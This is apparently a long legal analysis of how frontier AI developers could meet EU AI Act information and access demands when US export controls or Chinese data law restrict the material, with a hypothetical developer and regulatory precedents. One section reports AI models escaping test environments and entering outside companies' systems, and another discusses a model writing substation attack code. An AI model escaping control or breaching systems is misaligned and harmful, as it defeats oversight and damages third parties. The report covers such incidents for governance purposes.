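| 6. Incident record | Not for the copy in Dublin. Yes for logs and analysis stored in Hangzhou | Fairly safe for the Dublin copy |

Giving the Commission's testers a login is fairly safe because they would receive new answers rather than stored records. If Article 36 covered such answers, a chatbot company in China would need approval every time a foreign police officer used its app.

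The substation transcript is again the hardest item. The ministry's spokesperson said products made with a listed technology are outside the controls, so Tamarack could argue that attack code written by the model is a product and not the technology for making such code. That argument would not help with the rules on software flaws. Tamarack could tell the software's supplier about the flaw, wait until the repair is published, and then ask for approval to send the transcript. Until then, it could offer the AI Office a test on an invented control program, though the record of that test would also need approval if it were stored in Hangzhou.

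Tamarack can meet the five-day deadline for the hospital break-in if its staff in Dublin write the first report from the conversation records they already hold. They should not need anything from Hangzhou to report the dates, the harm and the order of events. The later analysis of causes will probably draw on logs in China, so the company should apply on the first day for approval to send them abroad.

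If the Chinese authorities refused to let Tamarack send the evaluation results abroad and the Commission insisted on them, Tamarack could not comply with both. The Commission could fine the company and order it to withdraw the model from the European market, but copies of the weights would still be on thousands of computers.

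## What disclosure rules let developers withhold

Disclosure rules differ on whether a developer may leave out the part of its file that it cannot lawfully send abroad. The Code of Practice allows some omissions that foreign law makes necessary, but the AI Act's formal powers include no such exception. California and New York let developers redact parts of what they publish, and require so little private disclosure that this problem rarely arises.

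### The Code's redaction clauses

The Code's safety and security chapter has a separate rule for each kind of document.

| Document | What the developer may leave out | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Nothing | 1.4 |
| Model Report | What "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it to remove | 7.7 |
| Reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers | What existing confidentiality obligations cover | 7.4 |
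| Incident reports | What other EU law requires it to remove | 9.2 |
| Published summaries | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken the safeguards | 10.2 |

The strictest rule covers the Framework, to which Samwald and colleagues request "(unredacted)" access within five business days of the company confirming it. This should rarely cause trouble, because the Framework describes procedures only at a high level. But Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe whether and by what process governments influence the company's release decisions. If Tamarack had joined the White House's testing framework, whose text is secret, it would have to describe how the NSA's findings affect its release dates. Measure 1.4 has no exception for secrets, but a general sentence would probably be enough.

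Developers can withhold information from a Model Report because of American secrecy law, but they cannot do so in an incident report. They can withhold information from an incident report because of EU data protection law, which Measure 7.7, the rule covering Model Reports, does not mention.

Measure 7.7 does not mention data protection, but this hardly matters because a voluntary code cannot authorise a company to break the GDPR. The missing exception in Measure 9.2 could matter more. Suppose Tamarack's record of the hospital break-in repeats a US agency's classified conclusion about who was behind the customer's account. The Espionage Act forbids Tamarack to send that conclusion, and the Code does not permit the company to omit it. Tamarack would have to leave it out anyway and tell the AI Office that something is missing. It could still supply the dates, the harm and the chain of events,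 so the breach of the Code would be small.

### Whether export controls are "national security laws"

The Code does not define the phrase. The Espionage Act and the Atomic Energy Act clearly qualify. Export controls are less certain, because the Export Control Reform Act serves foreign policy as well as national security. Tamarack would have the better argument where the control list gives national security as a reason for controlling the item.

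The word "required" in Measure 7.7 is harder to apply. A licence requirement forbids a company to send a document without permission, which the company can ask for, but it does not oblige anyone to redact the document. Until BIS refuses a licence or lets the Commission's deadline pass without deciding, Tamarack cannot really claim that American law requires the redaction. A sensible reading would still let it redact the passage while a timely application is pending and supply the full text later, but a company that never applied would have a weak case for redacting anything.

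An is-informed letter probably qualifies because it is a binding order under a statute, and it would be odd to accept the statute as a national security law but not the orders officials issue under it. A nonbinding request from an official does not qualify. The letter must also cover the document being withheld, and Lutnick's June letter covered Anthropic's models but did not mention reports about them.

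The phrase is hardest to apply to Chinese law. The Data Security Law fits the description because national security is among its declared aims. But Article 36 requires approval to release any data stored in China, and if that requirement alone justified redaction, a Chinese signatory could submit an empty Model Report. That would defeat the Code's objective of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and under the recitals signatories are to interpret every measure in light of that objective. The better reading is that the company must apply for approval and may remove only what the Chinese authorities refuse to release.

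The phrase also covers the laws of countries other than the developer's own. If Tamarack's testers kept some records only in Shanghai, Chinese law would apply to those records, and Tamarack could cite that law in a report to the AI Office. The AI Office might answer that Tamarack chose to keep the records there.

### Who checks a claim of secrecy

The redaction clause does not assign anyone to verify a developer's claim. It also does not require the developer to mark the gap, name the law or describe what is missing. A signatory could remove several paragraphs from a report without saying so and still argue that it had followed the clause's wording.

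The AI Office has few people to look into this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a similar figure for everyone in the office who works on AI safety. The office can also consult the 60 independent experts on its scientific panel, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Most of these people presumably know more about models than about American export law.

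Claims based on US export controls are relatively easy to check because the control list is public. The office can ask for the redacted item's classification number, the date of the licence application and BIS's reply. It cannot read a classified passage to judge whether the secrecy is justified, but it can ask the developer for a letter from the responsible US agency confirming the classification. A claim under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is the hardest to confirm because the law does not name the agency that gives approval.

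A careful developer would therefore attach a list of its redactions. Tamarack's entry for the substation transcript might give the page numbers, the export rule, the date of the licence application, a one-line description of the attack, and the place in the report where the test score appears. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for enforcement cases, similarly lets the Commission require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and describe each piece of redacted information. That procedure protects the company's secrets from other people who see the file and doesn't entitle the company to withhold them from the Commission, but the format would suit a Model Report.

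### No foreign-law excuse in a formal request

The Code's exception applies only to what a signatory submits under the Code. In the European Commission's official text, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act contain no equivalent exception, so the Commission could accept a redacted Model Report and later lawfully demand the redacted material.

The implementing regulation contains no such excuse either, and it does not mention export licences. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, about five weeks after Lutnick's letter showed how quickly an American order could cut off foreign access to a model. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

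Article 2 of the regulation also makes clear that the Commission can ask for a model's weights, which Article 92 left uncertain. Access may also include the source code, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it, but the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims. A developer could argue in court that this goes beyond Article 92, since an implementing regulation cannot enlarge the law it implements. That argument would be difficult to win because Article 92 allows access through "further appropriate technical means and tools".

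Two other provisions could conflict with an American licence. The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, but BIS might grant a licence only if the developer keeps such a log. A developer may also object to an outside expert who lacks the required expertise or independence. The regulation does not list nationality as a ground for objection, although the American rule on deemed exports depends on nationality.

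The Commission may grant a company more time if it asks before the deadline and gives reasons, after considering whether the delay would harm its investigation. A pending licence application looks like a good reason. The company can also dispute how much the Commission needs, because under Article 78 of the AI Act authorities may request only "strictly necessary" data. Tamarack might argue that the AI Office can judge the model's hacking ability without the last few lines of a working attack. That argument rests entirely on EU law, so a company could make it even if its own government had no objection to the disclosure.

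Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France could invoke this for information about a model that its army uses, which might indirectly benefit a Paris developer. The United States and China have no equivalent right under the EU treaties.

### What a refusal costs

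The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. If Tamarack's turnover was €8 billion, its maximum fine would be €240 million.

The Commission can impose the fine on a provider that "intentionally or negligently" fails to answer a request, fails to give access to a model, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that refuses because BIS has forbidden disclosure does so knowingly, so it would struggle to deny intent. The American order would more plausibly affect the size of the fine, since the Commission must consider the nature and gravity of the infringement and what is proportionate. The Commission must also take account of commitments made in codes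 of practice, so a signatory that redacted only what Measure 7.7 allows, and explained each gap, could ask for a lower fine.

Losing the European market would cost some companies more than the fine. The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary grounds for finding an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A missing transcript alone is unlikely to meet that test, but it might if the Commission had reason to think the transcript showed a danger the company had not controlled.

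If a company does not answer a first request, the Commission can send a second before the company faces a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

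The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. Tamarack could therefore challenge a decision demanding access to its model without first refusing and waiting for a fine. The challenge would not automatically suspend the demand, so Tamarack would also have to ask the court to suspend it temporarily.

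### Redactions in California and New York

California's SB 53 has the most detailed redaction rule, but it covers only the documents developers publish. A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

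The redaction rule in New York's RAISE Act works essentially the same way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have let state officials request the developer's safety protocol with redactions only where federal law required them. Under the final law, state officials see the same published document as the public.

Neither law recognises foreign law as a ground for redaction. A developer in Paris could not redact a paragraph from its Californian report just because French law protected it, and French national security is not a listed ground either. The developer would probably rely on trade secrets or public safety, which cover most of what a foreign government would want to hide. If neither applied, it could often write the framework in more general terms from the start.

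The redaction rule does not cover what developers send privately to California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's DIGIT. The developer writes its own short description of an incident, so it can report that a model helped someone attack a hospital without including attack code that would need redacting. But these reports must not mislead. If a developer omitted the main risk from a summary of the risks from internal use because an agency had classified that risk, the summary might comply with secrecy law and still give the state a false picture.

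California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If Tamarack's confidentiality agreement with the US agency forbade any mention of the substation test, the agreement would override SB 53. Neither the Code nor Article 91 gives such an agreement priority.

### Who can see the file in Europe

A government deciding whether to let information go to EU regulators will also consider who else might receive it. The main rules on this are in Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The Code's recitals apply the same article to documents that signatories submit under the Code.

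The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* lists the interests that this duty protects, including trade secrets and source code, public and national security, and information classified under "Union or national law". In an EU regulation, "national law" normally means the law of a member state, so it is unclear whether an American classification marking would count, though the marked passage might qualify as confidential business information. Article 78 also keeps the exceptions to trade secret protection in the EU's trade secrets directive, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

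The Commission can share the material with several groups inside the EU. National authorities and the Commission may exchange information confidentially. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must promise confidentiality and maintain security measures, which the Commission must consider before appointing them. When national authorities have exchanged information, Article 78 sometimes requires consulting the authority that supplied it before it is disclosed further, but does not require consulting the developer's home government.

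The article gives stricter protection to European police and immigration authorities that develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves. The technical documents stay on the authorities' premises, and only inspectors with a security clearance may see them. Lawmakers did not write a similar rule for foreign technology under export control.

The implementing regulation also creates a less obvious way for one developer's information to reach another's advisers. If the Commission brings a case against a developer, it must in principle let that developer's outside lawyers and technical experts read every document on the file without redactions, except internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. For example, Tamarack might answer the Commission's questions about a technique that a Chinese rival also uses, and the Commission might place the answer on the file in its case against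 the rival. The rival's own employees could not see it, but its hired experts might. The experts must keep the contents secret, though an American licensing officer would still want to know who they were. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can refuse access if the harm to Tamarack would outweigh the rival's right to defend itself.

### Passing information to third countries

Under Article 78(5), the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. The EU or the member state must also have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection. Neither the developer nor the government that allowed the information to leave its territory has to consent.

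An exporting state cares about onward sharing because it licenses exports to a particular recipient. BIS might let the AI Office read Tamarack's substation transcript but object to the Office passing it to a regulator in a third country with weaker computer security or closer ties to China. The EAR's reexport rules could apply, but BIS would struggle to enforce them against an EU institution and might not learn of the transfer.

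BIS could make a licence conditional on the Commission's promise not to pass the material on. The Commission might agree to this for a single transcript but would be less likely to accept a general ban, because Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings. If an AI model had found a way into electricity networks, European officials would want to warn other countries whose networks use the same software.

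Chinese officials would have the same concern about the United States. A Hangzhou developer's documents could reach an American agency if the EU and the United States made a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Chinese officials might therefore refuse to approve sharing the documents with the EU.

American state laws differ on whether officials may share reports with foreign regulators. DIGIT's discretion to share reports seems to extend to foreign governments, but California's list of permitted recipients includes only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. California's officials must also strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report.

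### The information requests of 2026

The Commission first used its power to request information in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they responded to outside safety advice and how they monitored the use of released models. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv's account suggests that most of these concerned copyright.

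The requests followed several incidents during security tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. The review covered 141,006 test runs (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

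On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these break-ins. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

It is unclear when the two companies received their requests. Faisal dates them to 14 October, but that was the day Virkkunen spoke about them in Dublin, and the topics she listed closely match those of August, so she may have been describing the earlier round. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the requests in October and cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.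 That would fit a second, narrower set of questions.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

Without relying on foreign law, OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse the EU AI Office's information requests by arguing that the AI Act does not apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption clearly covers these tests and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

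An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation, saying that the Commission would not police testing itself but could enforce the Act once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The official cited Hugging Face as an example, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

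On the wording alone, Scannell has the better argument about unreleased models. The exemption depends on when the activity happens, not on what damage it does. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as planned testing outside a laboratory to gather reliable data, and an accident hardly fits that definition.

The Commission has a stronger case when a model is already on sale. Faisal names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 among the models in Anthropic's three incidents, along with one the company had not released. An exemption for activity before a model goes on the European market would not cover a test run afterwards. The Commission can also ask whether a developer's general procedures were adequate, because signatories of the Code accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Sources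 quoted by Bloomberg described a similar theory, in which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment.

OpenAI may have weakened its position on this point. Euractiv reported in the summer that the company had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. A company can report an incident as a precaution without accepting that the law required it, but the Commission could fairly ask why OpenAI used that procedure if the Act did not apply.

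By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' answers.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly relied on foreign law to withhold anything from the Commission. Both replied to the requests, and the Commission has not publicly accused either of giving an incomplete answer. The replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contain redactions.

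## How earlier clashes between regulators were settled

No court or regulator is known to have ruled on a clash between two governments over information about a frontier model. Legion dropped its suit against the June order before a judge ruled. But auditors, airlines, banks and a maker of security scanners have faced demands from one government that another government's law forbade them to meet. Some of these disputes ended in a deal between the governments, while in others a judge had to decide how much weight to give the foreign law.

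### Audit papers from Chinese companies

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms, both American and foreign, that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after the Enron fraud. Its inspectors read the audit papers, which are the accountants' records of what they checked and found. For most of the next two decades, Chinese authorities refused to let the board properly inspect audits in China, arguing that the papers might contain state secrets. Since March 2020, China's Securities Law has also forbidden anyone to send documents about securities business out of the country without approval.

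The accounting firms mostly obeyed Beijing. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding papers it sought for fraud investigations. In 2014 an SEC judge ordered four of them suspended for six months, but the suspension never took effect. The four settled a year later for $500,000 each, after Chinese officials had begun to pass some of the papers to the SEC.

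Congress then put pressure on the companies whose accounts the firms audited. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law on 18 December 2020, according to the National Law Review. It required the SEC to identify companies whose auditors the board could not inspect, and to ban trading in their shares if this continued for three years in a row. Mondaq's *PCAOB and China sign agreement on audit firm inspections and investigations* (2022) put the value of the securities at risk at about $1.5 trillion.

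The PCAOB and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) calls it the most detailed and prescriptive agreement the board had ever reached with China. Under it, the board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff could see complete audit papers, keep what they needed and interview the auditors directly. According to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, the agreement built on arrangements from the 2010s, and its text is not public.

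Erica Williams, the board's chair, said in a statement (PCAOB, 2022) that the agreement was only a first step and that the board still had to test it. That autumn, more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board announced that it had received complete access. It later reported serious faults in seven of the eight audits, which suggests that the auditors had not shown it only audits chosen to look good.

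Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for Beijing to open the remaining files.

### Airline passenger records

In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Congress required airlines flying to the United States to give customs officials access to their passenger records. The records contain names, routes, payment details and sometimes meal requests, which can reveal a passenger's religion. The EU's data protection directive, the predecessor of the GDPR, prohibited sending such data to a country without adequate protection. Airlines that refused access risked fines of up to $6,000 per passenger and the loss of their landing rights.

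The Commission asked for time, and US officials put off enforcement until March 2003. European airlines then began to give access, although no agreement yet made this lawful. European authorities mostly tolerated it while the two sides negotiated.

In May 2004 the Commission found that US customs would protect passenger data adequately, and the EU concluded an agreement with the United States. The European Parliament challenged both decisions, and the EU Court of Justice annulled them on 30 May 2006. The Court held that the EU had used the wrong legal powers, because the transfers served public security and criminal law enforcement, which the directive did not cover. It did not rule on passengers' privacy.

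The annulment could have left the airlines exposed again, but the Court kept the Commission's finding in force until the end of September. The governments signed a temporary agreement in October, a longer one in 2007, and then the present treaty, which took effect in July 2012. Airlines had spent more than a year breaking European law, or at least risking it, before the first agreement, and the lasting treaty took more than ten years.

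### Telekom Deutschland and Bank Melli

In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Bank Melli Iran, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. Foreign companies that dealt with the bank risked American penalties. Telekom Deutschland, which supplied the branch's telephone and internet lines, ended all its contracts with the bank early. According to Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions*, Telekom Deutschland gave no reasons and had no authorisation from the European Commission.

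The EU blocking statute forbids European companies to obey the American sanctions, but Article 5 lets a company ask the Commission for an exemption if disobeying them would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. The company that the bank sued needed this exemption if it had acted because of the sanctions. A Hamburg appeal court asked the CJEU, the EU's Court of Justice, how to interpret Article 5.

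In December 2021 the Court held that the prohibition applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey the sanctions, it must prove it had another motive.

The Court then limited what a judge can do to a company that has broken the prohibition. Annulling the termination would force Telekom, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, to keep serving the bank. Because the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, the Hamburg court had to weigh the aims of the blocking statute against the likelihood and size of any losses to Telekom. It could also consider that Telekom had apparently never asked for an exemption.

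This dispute was between private companies over a service, and nobody had asked Telekom for documents. It is relevant here because the EU's highest court accepted that an American penalty can affect what European law may require of a company.

### Three Chinese banks in Washington

American investigators believed that a company in Hong Kong had obtained dollars for a North Korean state entity through accounts at three Chinese banks. In December 2017 they served the banks with subpoenas ordering them to produce records. Court papers do not name the banks, but Zagaris (2019), drawing on earlier reports, lists them as the Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank.

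Chinese law allowed the banks to release the records only through China's mutual legal assistance agreement with the United States, under which one government asks the other for evidence. The banks refused to produce them directly. In 2019 Chief Judge Beryl Howell ordered them to comply and held them in contempt when they did not. She fined them $50,000 a day but suspended her decision during the appeal, according to Clifford Chance's *US court ruling against Chinese banks in sanctions case reaffirms government subpoena* (2019). The appeal court unanimously upheld her decision on 30 July.

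Judge Tatel's opinion in *In re Sealed Case* (2019) explains why the courts enforced American subpoenas for Chinese banks' records. American judges weigh several factors based on comity, the respect one country's courts owe to another's laws. It counted in the banks' favour that they had acted in good faith and that the records were in China. But the investigation depended on the records, the subpoenas asked for a limited set of them, and the United States' national security interest in North Korea's nuclear programme outweighed China's interest in bank secrecy.

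Requesting records through the official agreement also looked unlikely to work. The United States had made 50 requests for bank records under it in ten years, and 35 of them had produced nothing relevant. China's justice ministry promised to handle a new request promptly, but the judges accepted the US government's view that another request would only cause delay.

The banks' last argument was foreign legal compulsion, the claim that a company should escape punishment because another state's law forced its conduct. Under the current restatement of American foreign relations law, an influential summary by legal scholars, a court may excuse a company or reduce its penalty if the company would probably suffer severe punishment abroad and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The argument failed because the banks did not show that severe punishment was likely. Howell had found no case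 in which China seriously punished a state-owned company for obeying a foreign court, and China's government held large stakes in all three banks.

Good faith can matter more when a court is choosing a punishment. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the US Supreme Court held that a judge should not have dismissed a Swiss company's whole lawsuit over its failure to produce some records, because Swiss secrecy law had prevented it from doing so. The judge could still draw conclusions against the company from the missing records.

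### Nuctech's mailboxes

The closest precedent to an AI Office request is the case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected its offices in Warsaw and Rotterdam to check whether Chinese subsidies were distorting competition. The inspectors asked for several employees' mailboxes. Nuctech replied that these were on its parent's servers in China and that releasing them without approval would break several Chinese laws, including Article 36 of the Data Security Law. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies* reports that a company that obstructs such an inspection risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its yearly turnover and further penalties for each day of delay.

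Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand while it considered the case. The court's president refused in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), writing that companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, rely on another country's rules to resist EU law. Otherwise, any company could avoid an investigation by moving its data abroad.

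He also found large gaps in Nuctech's evidence. The company had not shown that the mailboxes contained state secrets, that it or its parent had applied for approval, or that Chinese officials had refused. It also had not suggested another lawful way to supply the information. In March 2025 the vice-president of the Court of Justice upheld that decision, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026).

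These decisions concerned temporary relief, and the main case was still open in mid-June 2026. VBB (2026), the law firm that represents Nuctech, says the case concerns 21 mailboxes and whether the European subsidiaries actually have access to them. Simmons & Simmons expect the judgment to affect other EU investigations, possibly including those under AI law.

On 15 May 2026 China's justice ministry used the country's new rules on foreign jurisdiction to forbid any organisation or person from carrying out or helping with the EU's cross-border measures against Nuctech. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules and* (2026) translates the order, which gives no end date. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) reports a second order, in August, over an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com. Beijing issued both orders even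 though Nuctech sells in Europe and JD.com was trying to buy a European retail chain, so a Chinese AI developer's European business would not deter it from issuing a similar order about a model.

### Whether the foreign penalty was real

Judges in Washington and Luxembourg both doubted that China would punish the companies severely. An American developer could argue more convincingly that it risks severe punishment at home, because a wilful breach of the US export rules carries up to 20 years in prison and BIS enforces them. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence.

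The Commission could reply that BIS is not known to have punished anyone for answering an allied regulator. This would be fairly convincing if Tamarack had withheld a transcript because it might contain a few lines of controlled technology. It would be much less convincing after a letter like Lutnick's in June, which named the models, covered every foreigner and threatened prosecution.

Even certain punishment abroad might not excuse a developer from answering the Commission, because the main argument in *Nuctech* does not depend on how harsh the foreign law is. A developer that sells its model in Europe has accepted the AI Act. However, the General Court's president left open that foreign risks might exceptionally have to be weighed against the need to enforce EU law. The Charter also binds the Commission, so a company facing ruin in the United States could draw on *Bank Melli* to argue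 that a large fine under the AI Act would be disproportionate. That argument seems more likely to reduce the fine than to remove the duty to answer.

### Whether the company had asked

No one won outright by asking for permission, but failing to ask counted against both Telekom and Nuctech. Telekom could have asked the Commission for permission to follow American law, and Nuctech could have asked the Chinese authorities for permission to comply with the Commission.

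A company that asks its government for permission to share code can be refused, as happened in a recent private dispute. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported the case in *中国数据主权里程碑式案件* (2026), relying largely on the company's own lawyers. In July 2020 a Chinese company that makes AI software for automating office work settled a dispute with an American rival by promising to let an outside reviewer inspect its source code. Six weeks later China added AI interactive interfaces to its list of restricted exports. The company applied for a licence, which officials refused in January 2021. The company then offered to let the reviewer inspect the code in China.

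The American company said the other side had applied for the licence to create an obstacle, and argued that showing code to a reviewer was not a commercial export and needed no licence. An arbitrator in New York rejected the offer of an inspection in China and in 2023 awarded the American company $70 million. In October 2026 a Chinese court refused to enforce the award because it would override the government's decision on the licence. The losing company therefore kept its money in China, but it had lost on the merits abroad despite having a written refusal of the licence.

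The arbitrator was applying a contract, and a European court might well give more weight to a refused licence. Still, officials in Beijing evidently considered sending source code abroad for review an export, which should worry a Chinese developer that plans to show unpublished code to the AI Office.

The lesson about asking for permission applies well to an American developer, because BIS has a known procedure and an executive order gives the agencies up to 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. Tamarack can apply months before it releases a model. It cannot apply before an unforeseen incident, and a decision could take far longer than the five days allowed for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission would also want to see the application, because a company would have invited the refusal if it described its transcript to BIS as a cyberweapon and left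 out that the reader would be a public authority with a duty of confidentiality.

### How much the material mattered

The bank records were unique, and the investigators had asked for specific ones. The Commission could say the same of the substation transcript if Tamarack's decision to release the model depended on it. The Commission would find it harder to defend a demand for every hacking-test transcript, particularly if it could get its answer from a stand-in test.

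The 2019 case fits least well on the balance of security interests. The government demanding the records had a national security reason, and China had only its banking secrecy to set against it. If the AI Office asked Tamarack for a working attack on an electricity network, the government forbidding the transfer would have the security reason, and the EU would have to show that its interest in safe models was stronger. Tatel, writing for judges who had ordered Chinese banks to break Chinese law, acknowledged that Americans would be affronted if a foreign court ordered someone in the United States to break American law. In 1987 the same appeal court had refused to enforce a contempt order against a foreign bank, mainly because the order would have forced the bank to break another country's law within that country. Howell and Tatel both considered the 2019 case different, in part because the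 earlier investigation was a domestic law enforcement matter with less at stake for national security.

EU courts have shown less interest in this kind of balancing. Geopolitechs recounts a series of trade cases in which Chinese banks withheld loan records, citing secrecy rules. The Commission filled the gaps with assumptions unfavorable to the Chinese companies, and the EU courts largely supported it. The AI Act has no comparable rule allowing such assumptions. But a signatory of the Code has to explain why its model's risks are acceptable, so the AI Office could conclude that a report missing its most important transcript had not done this, without accusing anyone of obstruction.

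### Whether the governments could bargain

The audit and airline disputes lasted for years, and no court settled either. The audit dispute ended after the United States threatened to remove companies from its stock exchanges, and the airline dispute ended after it threatened to take away landing slots at its airports. The Commission can make a similar threat because it can keep a model off the European market.

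The threat of exclusion would be harder for the Commission to use. Chinese companies wanted American investors more than any single American investor needed them, whereas European hospitals, banks and ministries would lose a tool they rely on if the Commission excluded a leading American model. Washington could also respond with tariffs or another order like the one in June. A developer could leave, as PetroChina did, or keep its most capable model out of Europe from the start.

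A deal would still have advantages over a lawsuit. The audit agreement gave inspectors complete papers, which contempt fines had never done, and the passenger treaty gave airlines a lawful way to satisfy both governments. The United States and the EU also disagree less about AI safety testing than the United States and China did about audits. American export rules already include an exception for exports under an arrangement with a foreign government.

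The main reason to doubt that bargaining would work as well for frontier models is the time it takes. Audit papers from 2021 were still useful to an inspector in 2022, and an airline's passenger records have much the same fields every year. If the governments took even two years to agree on how the AI Office could see a model's hacking transcripts, the developer would have replaced that model several times by then.

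## Ways to inspect a model while keeping controlled information in place

A developer and a regulator can often arrange an inspection without waiting for their governments to agree, so that restricted information never reaches anyone the law forbids to have it. Which arrangement works depends on the type of restriction. The GDPR restricts sharing based on the recipient's location, American export law based on location and nationality, and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law based on whether the recipient is a foreign law enforcement authority.

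### The access methods in the Code of Practice

Measure 3.5 of the Code (Samwald et al.) lists four ways to give outsiders access to a model: through an API, on the developer's premises, on developer-provided hardware, or by publishing the weights for download. The measure is for independent external evaluators who study a model after its release. The AI Office has its own powers under Article 92 of the AI Act, but the same methods would suit it.

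The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and, where they exist, both versions' "chains-of-thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They may publish their findings. The developer can delay publication for more than 30 business days only if exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. An American official asked to approve the access would want to know about that time limit.

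Under Article 92, the developer can propose a method but does not make the final decision. The European Commission's implementing regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, so a login would not be enough if the Commission needed to examine the weights.

### Testing through an API

The Commission's experts can test Tamarack 3 by sending questions from Brussels to the model on a server in California, while the weights, code and documents stay where they are. Under the view of cloud services that BIS held until June 2026, this remote access is not an export. China's commerce ministry interprets its own draft rules the same way. The GDPR has little bearing on the testing if the experts invent their prompts.

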